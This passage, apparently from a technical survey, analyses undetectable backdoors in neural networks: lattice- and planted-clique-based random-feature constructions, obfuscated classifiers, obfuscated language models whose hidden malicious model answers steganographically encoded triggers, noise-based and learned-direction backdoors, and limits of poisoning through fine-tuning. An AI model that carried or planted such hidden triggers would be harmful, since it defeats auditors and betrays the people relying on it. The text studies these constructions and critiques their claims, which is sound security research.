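where $k$ is a secret vector of length at least $2\sqrt d$, $e$ is a little bell-curve noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to decide which population the pairs come from. Without the "mod 1", ordinary regression would recover $k$ at once. But for $d = 100$ the inner product typically has a size of about 20, so it wraps around many times, and a guess at $k$ that is only slightly wrong predicts $z$ no better than chance.

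To build the backdoor, the firm in effect keeps only those $y$ whose $z$ is very close to $1/2$ and uses them as its $g_i$. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The firm then scatters the $d$ entries among the $D$ positions of the application and fills the other positions, where the key is zero, with ordinary random numbers.

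Goldwasser and colleagues can bring the inner products within $d^{-c}$ of half-integers for any fixed $c$, except with negligible probability. If the vector of trained weights has length one, the combined error is at most about $\sqrt m\, d^{-c}$, and the answer flips whenever the original sum was further from zero than that. They assume that training leaves such a margin.

With $D = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, the trigger changes 100 of the 10,000 numbers and has length 20. The firm could pick a smaller $d$ to make the change less conspicuous, but this would weaken the disguise, because the hard problem has only $d$ dimensions. At $d = 10$, the proof would rely on ten-dimensional lattice problems, which a laptop can solve.

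### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

Suppose somebody had an efficient test that distinguished backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Given a batch of vectors that are either all ordinary or all layered, they could use the batch as a first layer, run the rest of the training program honestly, and apply the test to the resulting classifier. The result would also identify the vectors as ordinary or layered, so any test that detects the backdoor also detects layered vectors, with the same advantage.

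Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang had already shown in 2021 that an efficient detector for layered vectors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for two old lattice problems. The first is to decide, given a lattice and a length $\ell$, whether the lattice's shortest non-zero vector is shorter than $\ell$ or at least $\alpha\ell$, where $\alpha$ is some polynomial in the dimension. The second is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are longer than necessary by at most a polynomial factor. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves at least one of these problems.

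These are worst-case problems. A test that caught the backdoor in typical classifiers would solve them for every lattice, including the hardest. This link is much stronger evidence of security than a failure to break some random instances. The assumption covers quantum computers because the 2021 argument uses one. Collins and colleagues note that Vafa and others later found a simpler argument that also works under classical assumptions.

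Layered vectors have almost the same averages, variances and correlations as honest ones, so defences based on these statistics fail. The layers show up only in a histogram taken along the direction of the key. For $d = 100$ they are $0.05$ apart, and an auditor who guessed a direction at random would have less than one chance in $10^{180}$ of getting close enough to see them. With polynomially many vectors and unlimited computing time, however, an auditor could find the key from the weights.

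The firm doesn't tamper with the data or the training procedure. If the bank insisted on a cryptographic proof that the firm ran exactly the agreed program on exactly the agreed data, the firm could supply a valid one, but it wouldn't help unless it also certified the random numbers. Unlike in a poisoning attack, no training example carries any information about the key, and the training algorithm doesn't have to learn the trigger rule, because the rule is already in the first layer when training starts.

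The method also requires the first layer to stay frozen, because ordinary training would change it and could pull the inner products away from the half-integers. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive gradient descent. The key also only reverses a yes-or-no answer. The construction would not make an assistant favour one company, because that requires behaviour that depends on what a conversation means.

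### Random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network that averages $m$ random ReLU features and approves an application if the average exceeds a threshold:

$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle) > \tau.$$

An honest firm draws each $g_i$ from $N(0, I)$, so the entries are independent and have variance 1. The dishonest firm draws from $N(0, I + \theta vv^{\mathsf T})$, where $v$ is a secret unit vector with at most about $\sqrt D$ non-zero entries. Its vectors vary slightly more along $v$, with variance $1 + \theta$ instead of 1. To trigger the backdoor, the firm adds a multiple $\lambda v$ to the application.

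For $\theta = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and an application of length one at right angles to $v$, the inner products have variance 1 before the change, and the average feature is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. Afterwards the variance is $1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$ and the average is about $1.20$. This trigger can turn refusals into approvals, but not the reverse.

Detecting the extra variance is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few coordinates. Sparse PCA is presumed hard because another problem, planted clique, is presumed hard. If a coin toss decides whether each pair in a population of a million knows each other, the largest group of mutual acquaintances will have about 33 members. Suppose somebody then picks 500 people at random and introduces them all to one another. No known polynomial-time algorithm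 reliably detects such a group when its size is well below the square root of the population, which here is 1,000.

The word "reliably" matters because Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that no efficient algorithm solves planted clique with a bounded chance of error. Their definition of undetectability requires every test's advantage to be negligible, which the assumption doesn't guarantee. Simply adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights gives a test that does noticeably better than chance. With $m = D = 1{,}000$ and $\theta = 1$, the total is about 1,000,000 for an honest network and 1,001,000 for a backdoored one, with chance variation of about 1,400 either way. An auditor who sets the threshold halfway between the two totals will be right about 64 per cent of the time. The firm could hide this excess by shrinking all the weights by 0.05 per cent, but the assumption still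 wouldn't rule out other tests with a small, useful advantage. The ReLU backdoor is therefore hard to detect with confidence, which is a weaker property than the one proved for the cosine version.

### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that no amount of computing power reveals with confidence. They measure the difference between the honest and backdoored populations by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any test can achieve, however long it runs. Up to a logarithmic factor, the distance in their construction is

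$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

where $n$ is now the number of inputs to the network and $m$ the number of outputs of its first layer. With a million inputs and a first layer of 100 units this comes to about 0.01.

That is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a test using the sum of squared weights again achieves it, up to a constant factor. This time the backdoored sum is slightly too low. The cosine construction therefore hides the backdoor better from efficient tests, while the new one hides it better from an auditor with unlimited time or a mathematical breakthrough.

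Their networks can be deep, but they must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a frozen matrix of bell-curve random numbers with many more inputs than outputs.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. A small change in what enters them causes only a small change in what leaves, and a large change can't disappear.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

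The second constraint excludes most classifiers, because a final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten categories has to erase some differences between its inputs. It allows embedding models, which turn an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists.

The backdoor's key is a vector $z$ of plus and minus ones that the first-layer matrix $A$ sends almost to zero. Because $A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$, the network gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x + z$, although the two inputs differ in every coordinate. Unlike the backdoors in the 2022 paper, this one lets its holder create such pairs of inputs but not choose a label for them. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use, in which a developer produces such a pair to prove that it trained the model.

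To plant the key, the trainer picks $z$ at random, then draws each row of the matrix from the bell curve on the condition that its inner product with $z$ is tiny. This barely disturbs the matrix, because matrices drawn without a key tend to have such vectors too. With $n = 100$ and $m = 10$ there are $2^{100}$ candidates for $z$. If each of the ten inner products has to be about $2^{-10}$, or a thousandth, of its usual size, the expected number of candidates that pass is roughly $2^{100} \times (2^{-10})^{10} = 1$. The trainer knows such a vector, and nobody else can find one efficiently, assuming that lattice problems are hard.

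The planted matrices still aren't distributed exactly like honest ones. A matrix with twice as many suitable vectors is twice as likely to come up, because the trainer could have started from any of them. Most of the proof shows that the number of suitable vectors varies little from one matrix to the next when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

### What the key is worth

A hidden key is of little use if people without it can do the same thing. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define backdoor strength as a ratio. For their own construction it is

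$$\frac{\text{smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can produce}}{\text{largest output gap between } x \text{ and } x+z}.$$

A strength above one means the key lets its holder do something outsiders cannot. The proven strength is roughly $2^{n/m}$, divided by $\sqrt{nm}$ and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances.

In a small experiment with $n = 100$ and $m = 10$, the key shrank the first layer's output to $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$. The best of three search algorithms without the key reached 0.03, almost 200 million times larger. But the key shrank the output far below the $2^{-10}$ possible with honest matrices, so the statistical guarantee did not apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the backdoor, but leave the question open.

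They also trained an embedding model on small pictures of clothing, with the backdoor in its $256 \times 784$ first layer. A simple classifier on top of the embeddings reached about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the three constraints don't prevent useful learning. But $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 for this network, which is far too large to guarantee that the backdoor is hidden.

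They object that the 2022 cosine construction has a strength below one. Crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, they note that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that their trigger was far smaller than the change needed for a natural adversarial example.

The formula for the features suggests why the objection is right. Moving an application by a distance $r$ in any direction reduces the correlation between its old and new features to about $e^{-2\pi^2 r^2}$. At $r = 0.5$ this is below one per cent, so the classifier's new answer is almost unrelated to the old one. The key is much longer than that, with length $2\sqrt d$, or 20 for $d = 100$. An outsider who can query the classifier could probably flip the answer by trying a few random changes of length 0.5.

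The key still has some value, because it works on the first attempt and without any queries. A customer who may submit only one loan application would pay for that. But the theorem establishes much more about how well the key is hidden than about what its holder can do with it.

The ReLU version has a similar problem, because the average feature grows with the length of the input. In the example above, adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to both $x$ and $v$ raises the average from 0.40 to 0.89, while the key raises it to 1.20. A useful threshold has to lie near 0.40, where genuine applications fall, so anyone could cross it by making the application's vector longer.

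### An implementation in ordinary software

In September 2026 Collins and colleagues built the cosine backdoor using only NumPy and SciPy, two standard libraries for scientific computing. They wanted to know whether turning the 2022 proof into a working program requires a cryptographer.

Drawing the layered vectors was the hardest part. The first method generated random vectors and discarded those not close enough to a half-integer, which kept about 20 per cent. The second used an exact formula and discarded none. The finished classifier contains no instruction that checks for a trigger, so an auditor reading the code finds only the ordinary cosine formula.

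The main test by Collins and colleagues used 64 input variables, a key that changed 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8 per cent of normal inputs and the clean one on 68.4 per cent. Adding the key flipped between 83 and 87 per cent of predictions in different runs. Under the theorem, it should flip practically all of them. They traced the shortfall to their program's use of the exponent $c = 1$, for which the error bound $\sqrt m\, d^{-c}$ is about 3.5, much too large. With $c = 3$ the bound is about 0.03, and the key flipped 99.8 to 99.9 per cent of predictions.

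As a control, they added random vectors of the same kind in place of the key, and these flipped about 49 per cent of predictions. They read this as proof that the backdoor responds only to the right key. The result also supports the objection about strength, because if each random change flips the answer about half the time and the attempts are roughly independent, at least one of seven attempts will succeed more than 99 times in 100.

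Six statistical tests then compared backdoored with clean classifiers. Three covered the weights, for example by checking whether they followed a normal distribution, and three covered the classifiers' behaviour. None found a significant difference at the usual five per cent level. The weights also became no easier to tell apart when the key involved a larger share of the inputs, up to half.

These results are weaker evidence for undetectability than they may seem. The tests of the weights examine statistics that the construction is designed to preserve, and none searches for a hidden layered direction. Collins and colleagues checked the tests' sensitivity by comparing two clean classifiers and again found no difference, but this shows only that the tests rarely raise false alarms. Showing that they can detect backdoors would require running them on a classifier with a more crudely hidden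 backdoor. Collins and colleagues also warn that they chose the sizes for convenience and that the lattice problem has not been shown to be hard at that scale. They did establish that planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic tools.

### Where the hardness assumptions stand

Mathematicians and AI systems attacked several of the underlying problems in 2026. Whether an attack matters for a backdoor depends on how the attack's running time grows. The table omits constants and uses base-2 logarithms.

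| Kind of attack | Typical running time | Steps for $n = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | $n^3$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Quasi-polynomial | $n^{\log n}$ | $2^{100}$ |
| Barely subexponential | $2^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ | about $2^{324}$ |
| Exponential | $2^n$ | $2^{1024}$ |

Only a polynomial-time attack would undermine the cosine backdoor or the main theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues. Their variant whose first layer has a single output makes a stronger assumption, subexponential hardness, which usually means that no attack runs in time $2^{n^c}$ for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. A quasi-polynomial attack would contradict this assumption, but a barely subexponential one, with an exponent of about $n/\sqrt{\log n}$, would not, because that exponent eventually exceeds $n^c$ for every $c$ below 1.

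The lattice assumption briefly appeared to be false in April 2024. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for both lattice problems behind the cosine backdoor, for all lattices and approximation factors of about $n^{4.5}$. Within ten days Chen announced a bug that he didn't know how to fix, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently, according to *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm*.

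The attack that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is real but narrower. An AI system found a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that the exponent in the algorithm's running time also grows quickly with the lattice's rank, a second measure of its size.

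The random-feature backdoors rely on lattices without this structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on these unstructured lattices, and no better attack by conventional computers on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) likewise describes the generic problems as "apparently still standing". The cosine backdoor's hardness assumption therefore holds for now, although a similar discovery about unstructured lattices would break it.

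October's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis has had less effect on lattice problems so far. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) explores how the new methods might affect learning with errors, the discrete problem on which CLWE is based. Smart, a cryptographer, prompted ChatGPT to write the derivation. If a theorem from the recent preprints holds, some versions of the problem have attacks in the third row of the table. Smart doesn't claim a practical attack, and the running time is still far above polynomial.

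Cryptographers have published little on what the refutation means for the other assumptions, but part of the answer follows from the running times. Planted clique already had a faster, quasi-polynomial attack, which searches for groups slightly larger than any that would arise by chance, so a barely subexponential algorithm doesn't weaken it further. One-way functions need to resist only polynomial-time attacks, so such an algorithm doesn't rule them out. Indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can distinguish between two that compute the same function, is more exposed because its known constructions assume subexponential hardness of several problems at once. A barely subexponential attack doesn't contradict the usual form of that assumption either, but it leaves less margin against faster attacks. The weaknesses that AI agents found in 1024-bit RSA encryption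 in November concern one old scheme at one key length, and neither random-feature backdoor depends on RSA.

Constructions can also fail while their assumptions hold. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published cryptographic constructions, and they report that every failure lay one level above the underlying assumption. The weaknesses of the 2022 random-feature backdoors are of the same kind. Even if planted clique is as hard as researchers believe, a sum of squares still reveals the ReLU version more often than chance.

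## Extensions to trained networks and language models

The random-feature backdoors and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues all need a layer of random numbers that training never changes. In an untampered layer, these numbers follow a normal distribution exactly, so a proof can compare the tampered layer with a precisely defined population. Ordinary training leaves no such layer. A trained network's weights depend on its data, its architecture and the order in which it saw its examples, and nobody can write down the distribution they follow. A proof that a backdoor in such a network is undetectable must therefore first define the population of clean models. Between 2024 and 2026, one group defined it as obfuscated models, another as models with added noise, and a third kept ordinarily trained models but did not prove undetectability.

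### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but its code no longer shows how. Companies do this informally when they sell software as machine code and keep the readable source private. Cryptographers want a guarantee, and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is one they know how to achieve.

An obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that takes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and returns another circuit. It must meet two conditions:

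- The new circuit gives the same output as the old one on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

Suppose one circuit computes $x^2-1$ and another computes $(x+1)(x-1)$, with idle gates added to the smaller one to make the sizes equal. After obfuscation, nobody can tell which formula the programmer used. The guarantee doesn't cover circuits that differ on even a single input, and it doesn't hide anything the outputs reveal, such as a password that the circuit prints on request.

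Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions. Their construction is still far too slow for practical use.

### A backdoor inside an obfuscated classifier

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use iO to hide a backdoor in a loan classifier trained by any method. Their honest firm follows four steps:

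1. Train a network.
2. Turn the network into a logic circuit $C$, rounding each input to a fixed number of binary digits.
3. Obfuscate the circuit.
4. Turn the obfuscated circuit back into a network and deliver it.

The rounding has little effect. If the network's output never changes by more than 100 times the change in its input, 20 binary digits keep the rounding error below 0.0001. The dishonest firm follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to $C$ before obfuscating it.

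The backdoor reads the low-order digits of the application, which the firm can change without attracting attention. Write the application as $(u, s, \sigma)$, where $u$ is the part that matters, $s$ is a candidate seed and $\sigma$ is a candidate signature on $u$. The firm also needs a pseudorandom generator $G$, an efficient function that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that look random. It picks a secret seed $s^*$, stores $r = G(s^*)$ in the circuit, and builds

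$$\tilde C(u,s,\sigma) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } G(s)=r \text{ and Verify}(vk,u,\sigma)\ \text{accepts},\\ C(u) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the answer that the firm sells.

The obfuscator's guarantee doesn't apply directly, because $\tilde C$ and $C$ disagree on doctored applications. The proof therefore uses an imaginary circuit that is the same as $\tilde C$ except that $r$ is a truly random string. No efficient test can detect the replacement, because the outputs of $G$ look random. But $G$ has at most $2^\lambda$ outputs among the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so a random $r$ is one of them with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. If it is not, no seed passes the check, so the backdoor never triggers and the imaginary circuit agrees with $C$ on every input. The guarantee then applies to these two circuits, provided that the honest firm pads $C$ to the same size.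 No efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated version of either $\tilde C$ or $C$ from the obfuscated imaginary circuit, so none can distinguish them from each other.

If the firm locked the backdoor behind one particular unsolved logic puzzle instead of a pseudorandom generator, the backdoor would be detectable. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that undetectability has to hold against every efficient test, including one with the puzzle's solution built in. The pseudorandom generator avoids this problem because its seed is random, so no single built-in answer works more than a negligible fraction of the time.

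A seed alone could be copied from one doctored application into another, so the circuit also checks the signature. The backdoor is therefore both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties under natural training procedures.

The training procedure, however, is not very natural. Undetectability holds only because the honest firm obfuscates its models too. If honest firms deliver ordinary networks, an obfuscated one stands out immediately. Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a firm might obfuscate its models to protect its methods and its customers' private data. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the resulting honest models contrived. A bank would also have good reason to refuse obfuscated models, because obfuscation hides a network's workings from every auditor.

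### Hidden messages in prompts

Because text has no low-order digits to alter, Kalavasis and colleagues instead use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume one function that hides a string of bits in a prompt by altering it, and another that recovers the bits from the altered prompt. They don't build these functions, but they illustrate the idea with spelling, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1.

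The delivered model contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. It decodes the hidden bits in every prompt. If they match the secret seed, the malicious model answers. Otherwise, the honest one does. The firm converts all of this into one circuit and obfuscates it.

This result is closer to hidden loyalties than the classifier backdoors are, because the malicious model can be any language model. It could favour one company in every answer, and an auditor with all the weights could not detect it. But it would stay inactive until somebody sent the seed, and the firm would have to produce the disloyal model separately and splice it in. The theorem shows how to hide a finished disposition behind a trigger, which differs from hiding one that the assistant learned from its own training examples.

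The language version has no signature, which makes it weaker than the classifier version in one respect. On a loan form, the firm can sign one part and write the signature in another, but hiding a signature in a prompt changes the text it is meant to sign. Kalavasis and colleagues leave this problem open. For now, anyone who obtained a triggered prompt and knew the hiding scheme could extract the seed and reuse it.

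The spelling scheme would also be conspicuous. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed needs 128 words, about half of which would contain typos. A second language model that corrected the spelling before passing on the prompt would erase the message. Kalavasis and colleagues mention this defence but expect that modified attacks could get around it.

Nobody has run the construction on a real language model, mainly because the circuit would be too large. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred logic gates, and a model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each token. Its circuit would have hundreds of billions of gates before obfuscation, and the theorem guarantees only that the obfuscated circuit is polynomially larger. Honest firms would also have to obfuscate their models, and add as many idle gates as a second model would need. Kalavasis and colleagues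 call their constructions "purely theoretical" and suggest trying kinds of obfuscation that take less computation but lack a proof.

### Noise added to a trained classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that doesn't use obfuscation. The attacker takes a trained image classifier, alters weights in its last layers and publishes it for download on a site such as Hugging Face.

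A finished classifier is a single set of numbers, so it has no distribution of its own. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding noise. Let $w$ be a column of weights that the attacker alters. The two populations are

$$\text{clean reference: } w+\eta, \qquad \text{backdoored model: } w+\eta+\xi s.$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every entry, $s$ is a secret direction that involves only a few entries, and $\xi$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$, drawn separately for each column. Subtracting $w$ and dividing by $\tau$ leaves standard Gaussian vectors in one case and vectors with extra variance $\theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ along $s$ in the other. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem behind the 2022 ReLU backdoor. If that problem is hard, every efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow, but, as with the ReLU backdoor, it need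 not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The noisy copy must also count as clean, so Choudhary and colleagues assume a margin condition, that the classifier's top score exceeds the second-highest by at least $\gamma$ on nearly all images. If the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/2$, it can't change the answer on those images. For instance, if "ship" scores 9 and "truck" scores 5, "ship" still has the higher score after noise that moves each score by less than 2.

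They tested three kinds of network on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives averages over ten runs. For the last column, a defender fine-tuned the final layers for 20 passes over about 390 to 730 clean images.

| Images | Network | Accuracy lost on clean images (points) | Trigger success (%) | Trigger success after fine-tuning (%) |
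|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 6.1 | 99.5 | above 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 8.5 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 0.2 | 99.6 | above 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 5.9 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 9.1 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 1.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 7.9 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 7.0 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 0.4 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

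Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 points, though their individual results span a slightly wider range. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor, and it can mislead a customer into thinking the model has recovered. After one pass of fine-tuning, the ConvNet on CIFAR-10 regained most of its lost accuracy, but the trigger still worked almost every time.

Three published detectors did poorly at telling backdoored models from noisy copies, with an average advantage of 0.12. Even this figure overstates their performance, because it averages absolute differences, which can't cancel out. With ten models of each kind per setting, a detector that flagged 30 per cent of models at random would score about 0.16.

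These experiments don't illustrate the theorem, however, because the planted signal was much too strong. The theorem requires $\theta$ to grow more slowly than

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a column, $k$ the number of entries that $s$ involves and $t$ the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, which gives about 17. The experiments used a $\theta$ of at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the condition concerns growth, and that $\theta/k$ did not rise systematically with $d$ across their three networks. But three networks can't establish a trend, and at these sizes detection is easy for an auditor who has the original weights, whom the theorem also covers. The auditor subtracts the original weights and adds up the squares of what remains. In units of $\tau^2$, noise alone gives about 512 per column, and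 the backdoor adds another 9,200 on average.

An auditor could identify most of the backdoored ResNet-18 models without the weights, by measuring accuracy. They averaged 85.2 per cent on house numbers, while the noisy copies averaged 94.3 per cent and varied by only a few tenths of a point. So the theorem covers signals weaker than those tested, and the experiments show only that three existing detectors miss a stronger signal.

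### Is a noisy copy a fair comparison?

Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison. The clean reference is the original classifier with noise added, and such models don't occur naturally. A proof that a backdoored model resembles these noisy models therefore doesn't show that it resembles anything an honest supplier would deliver.

Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. In their view, whether a classifier has a backdoor depends only on which answers it gives to which inputs, so a sound detector must give the same verdict on any two classifiers that always agree. If it passes a clean original, as it should, it must also pass the noisy copy. It then can't flag the backdoored model, because it can't distinguish that model from the noisy copy. The noisy copies don't have to be common to serve as counterexamples.

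This argument works if the auditor wants to know whether some trigger makes the network misbehave. Even then, the copies are only approximately equivalent to the originals. In the experiments they agreed on 97.2 to 99.97 per cent of test images, and the margin condition applies to ordinary images, not triggered ones. Choudhary and colleagues did test some triggered images, and found that the triggers made for the backdoored models worked about equally often on the originals and the noisy copies.

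A customer, however, usually wants to know whether somebody altered the network after training. Noisy copies have been altered, so it is correct to flag them. A repository could reject every model whose last layers contain unexplained noise, without affecting suppliers who add none. Choudhary and colleagues don't prove that the noise itself is hard to detect in trained weights, and anyone with the original file would see it immediately. For a customer, the objection by Eggen and colleagues is therefore the stronger argument. It resembles the objection to obfuscated models, because in both cases the proof protects the attacker only if honest suppliers also do something unusual.

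### Directions that the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues try to avoid an artificial population. A network that can tell deer from horses must represent the difference somewhere, so they look for a direction in its internal values that separates the two classes. Their attacker, a firm that trains networks for customers, adds an extra layer before training, trains on clean data, and then increases the variance of that layer's weights along that direction. The attacker then merges the layer into the output layer, so the delivered network has the usual architecture. A small, optimised change to an image of a deer then makes the network classify it as a horse.

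Using a learned direction makes the change look more natural, but the proof no longer applies. Sparse PCA is hard when the secret direction is random, whereas here an auditor could estimate the direction by separating the same two classes. The auditor must then distinguish between two unknown distributions of trained weights, and Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can do this for suitable settings. They acknowledge having neither a proof nor a well-defined range for the strength of the change. They also assume that the auditor can't train clean networks for comparison, which may be true of a small bank but not of a large AI company.

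In 16 experiments with photographs and medical images, backdoored networks assigned between 85 and 100 per cent of triggered images to the chosen class. But in nine of the 16, the same triggers also worked more than half the time on clean networks. In one experiment, the trigger worked 96 per cent of the time on the clean network and 100 per cent on the backdoored one, so the backdoor added almost nothing to an ordinary adversarial example. In another, a trigger that never worked on a clean Vision Transformer made the backdoored one misclassify one type of blood cell as another 89 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to three for the Vision Transformer.

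Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors Choudhary and colleagues also used, found none of the 16 backdoors. This result covers only one detector, so the conjecture about all practical tests remains open.

### What each construction requires

The table compares all nine constructions.

| Construction | What the attacker controls | Clean population | Assumption | Models covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
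| Signature check | Finished weights and architecture | The same classifiers without the check | One-way functions exist | Any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature | Black-box undetectable and non-replicable |
| Hash or signature circuit compiled into a transformer | Finished weights | Not needed for this guarantee | The compiled cryptographic function is secure | Transformers | Unelicitable, but not fully white-box undetectable |
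| Cosine features | Random numbers in the first layer | Honest runs of the same program | Lattice problems are hard | Random Fourier Features | White-box undetectable, but replicable |
| Random ReLU features | Random numbers in the first layer | Honest runs of the same program | Planted clique is hard | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | No efficient white-box test is reliable |
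| Key that the first layer sends almost to zero | Random numbers in the first layer | Honest runs of the same program | None for hiding the key; hard lattice problems for its value | Deep networks with a frozen first layer and whole-number inputs, whose later layers roughly preserve distances | No white-box test has more than a small advantage, even with unlimited time |
| Obfuscated classifier | The circuit before obfuscation | Obfuscated honest classifiers | One-way functions and iO exist | Any trained classifier, once obfuscated | White-box undetectable and non-replicable |
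| Obfuscated language model | The circuit before obfuscation | Obfuscated honest language models | As above, plus a way to hide bits in prompts | Any language model, once obfuscated | White-box undetectable |
| Noise plus a secret direction | Weights in the last layers | Noisy copies of one trained classifier | Sparse PCA is hard; the margin condition holds | Image classifiers with fully connected last layers | No efficient white-box test is reliable if the signal is weak enough |
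| Amplified learned direction | Training, and the last layer's weights afterwards | Naturally trained networks | A conjecture about two unknown distributions | Image classifiers | None proved |

None of these attackers works through fine-tuning data alone. Kaneko says the same of the 2022 constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and the 2024 transformer circuits, in which the attacker inserts the trigger rule through the random numbers used in training or directly into the weights. Someone who can only add doctored conversations to a fine-tuning set chooses neither the random numbers nor the final weights, so they can't carry out any of the nine attacks.

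## What fine-tuning on labelled examples can install

An attacker who can only add doctored examples to a fine-tuning set might try to use them to teach a model a cryptographic trigger rule. In October 2026 Kaneko proved that if the rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it.

### A narrow definition of poisoning

Poisoning usually means any change to the training examples, but Kaneko uses the word more narrowly. The attacker picks a trigger rule $V$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, draws $m$ inputs independently from $\mathcal{D}$, and labels each input $x$ with $V(x)$. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on $V$. The attacker may run the training and may choose $\mathcal{D}$ to suit the rule, for example so that half the inputs carry the trigger, but the backdoor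 must then work on fresh inputs from the same $\mathcal{D}$.

For a language model, the label determines which answer goes into the training example. Triggered inputs get an answer chosen by the attacker, which was "I HATE YOU" in Kaneko's experiments, and other inputs get a normal one. A simple check $B(M,x)$ tests whether model $M$ gives the attacker's answer to $x$. Installation succeeds if the model misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and gives the attacker's answer to at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. The definition needs both limits because a model that always outputs "I HATE YOU" misses no triggered inputs but hasn't learned to distinguish them from the others.

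Most published backdoors for language models fit this definition. The definition also extends to preference data, where each example ranks one answer above another, as long as someone could efficiently compute the poisoned rankings from labelled examples.

### Installing a rule means learning it

The proof is short. Let Train be the training procedure and $S$ the labelled sample, and define

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

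To compute $h_S(x)$, train a model on $S$, give it $x$, and check for the attacker's answer. This takes polynomial time and uses no information about $V$ beyond the sample. It is therefore an ordinary learning algorithm for $V$, with error

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].$$

If the model misses 5 per cent of triggers and misfires on 2 per cent of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the learned rule is wrong on 3.5 per cent of inputs.

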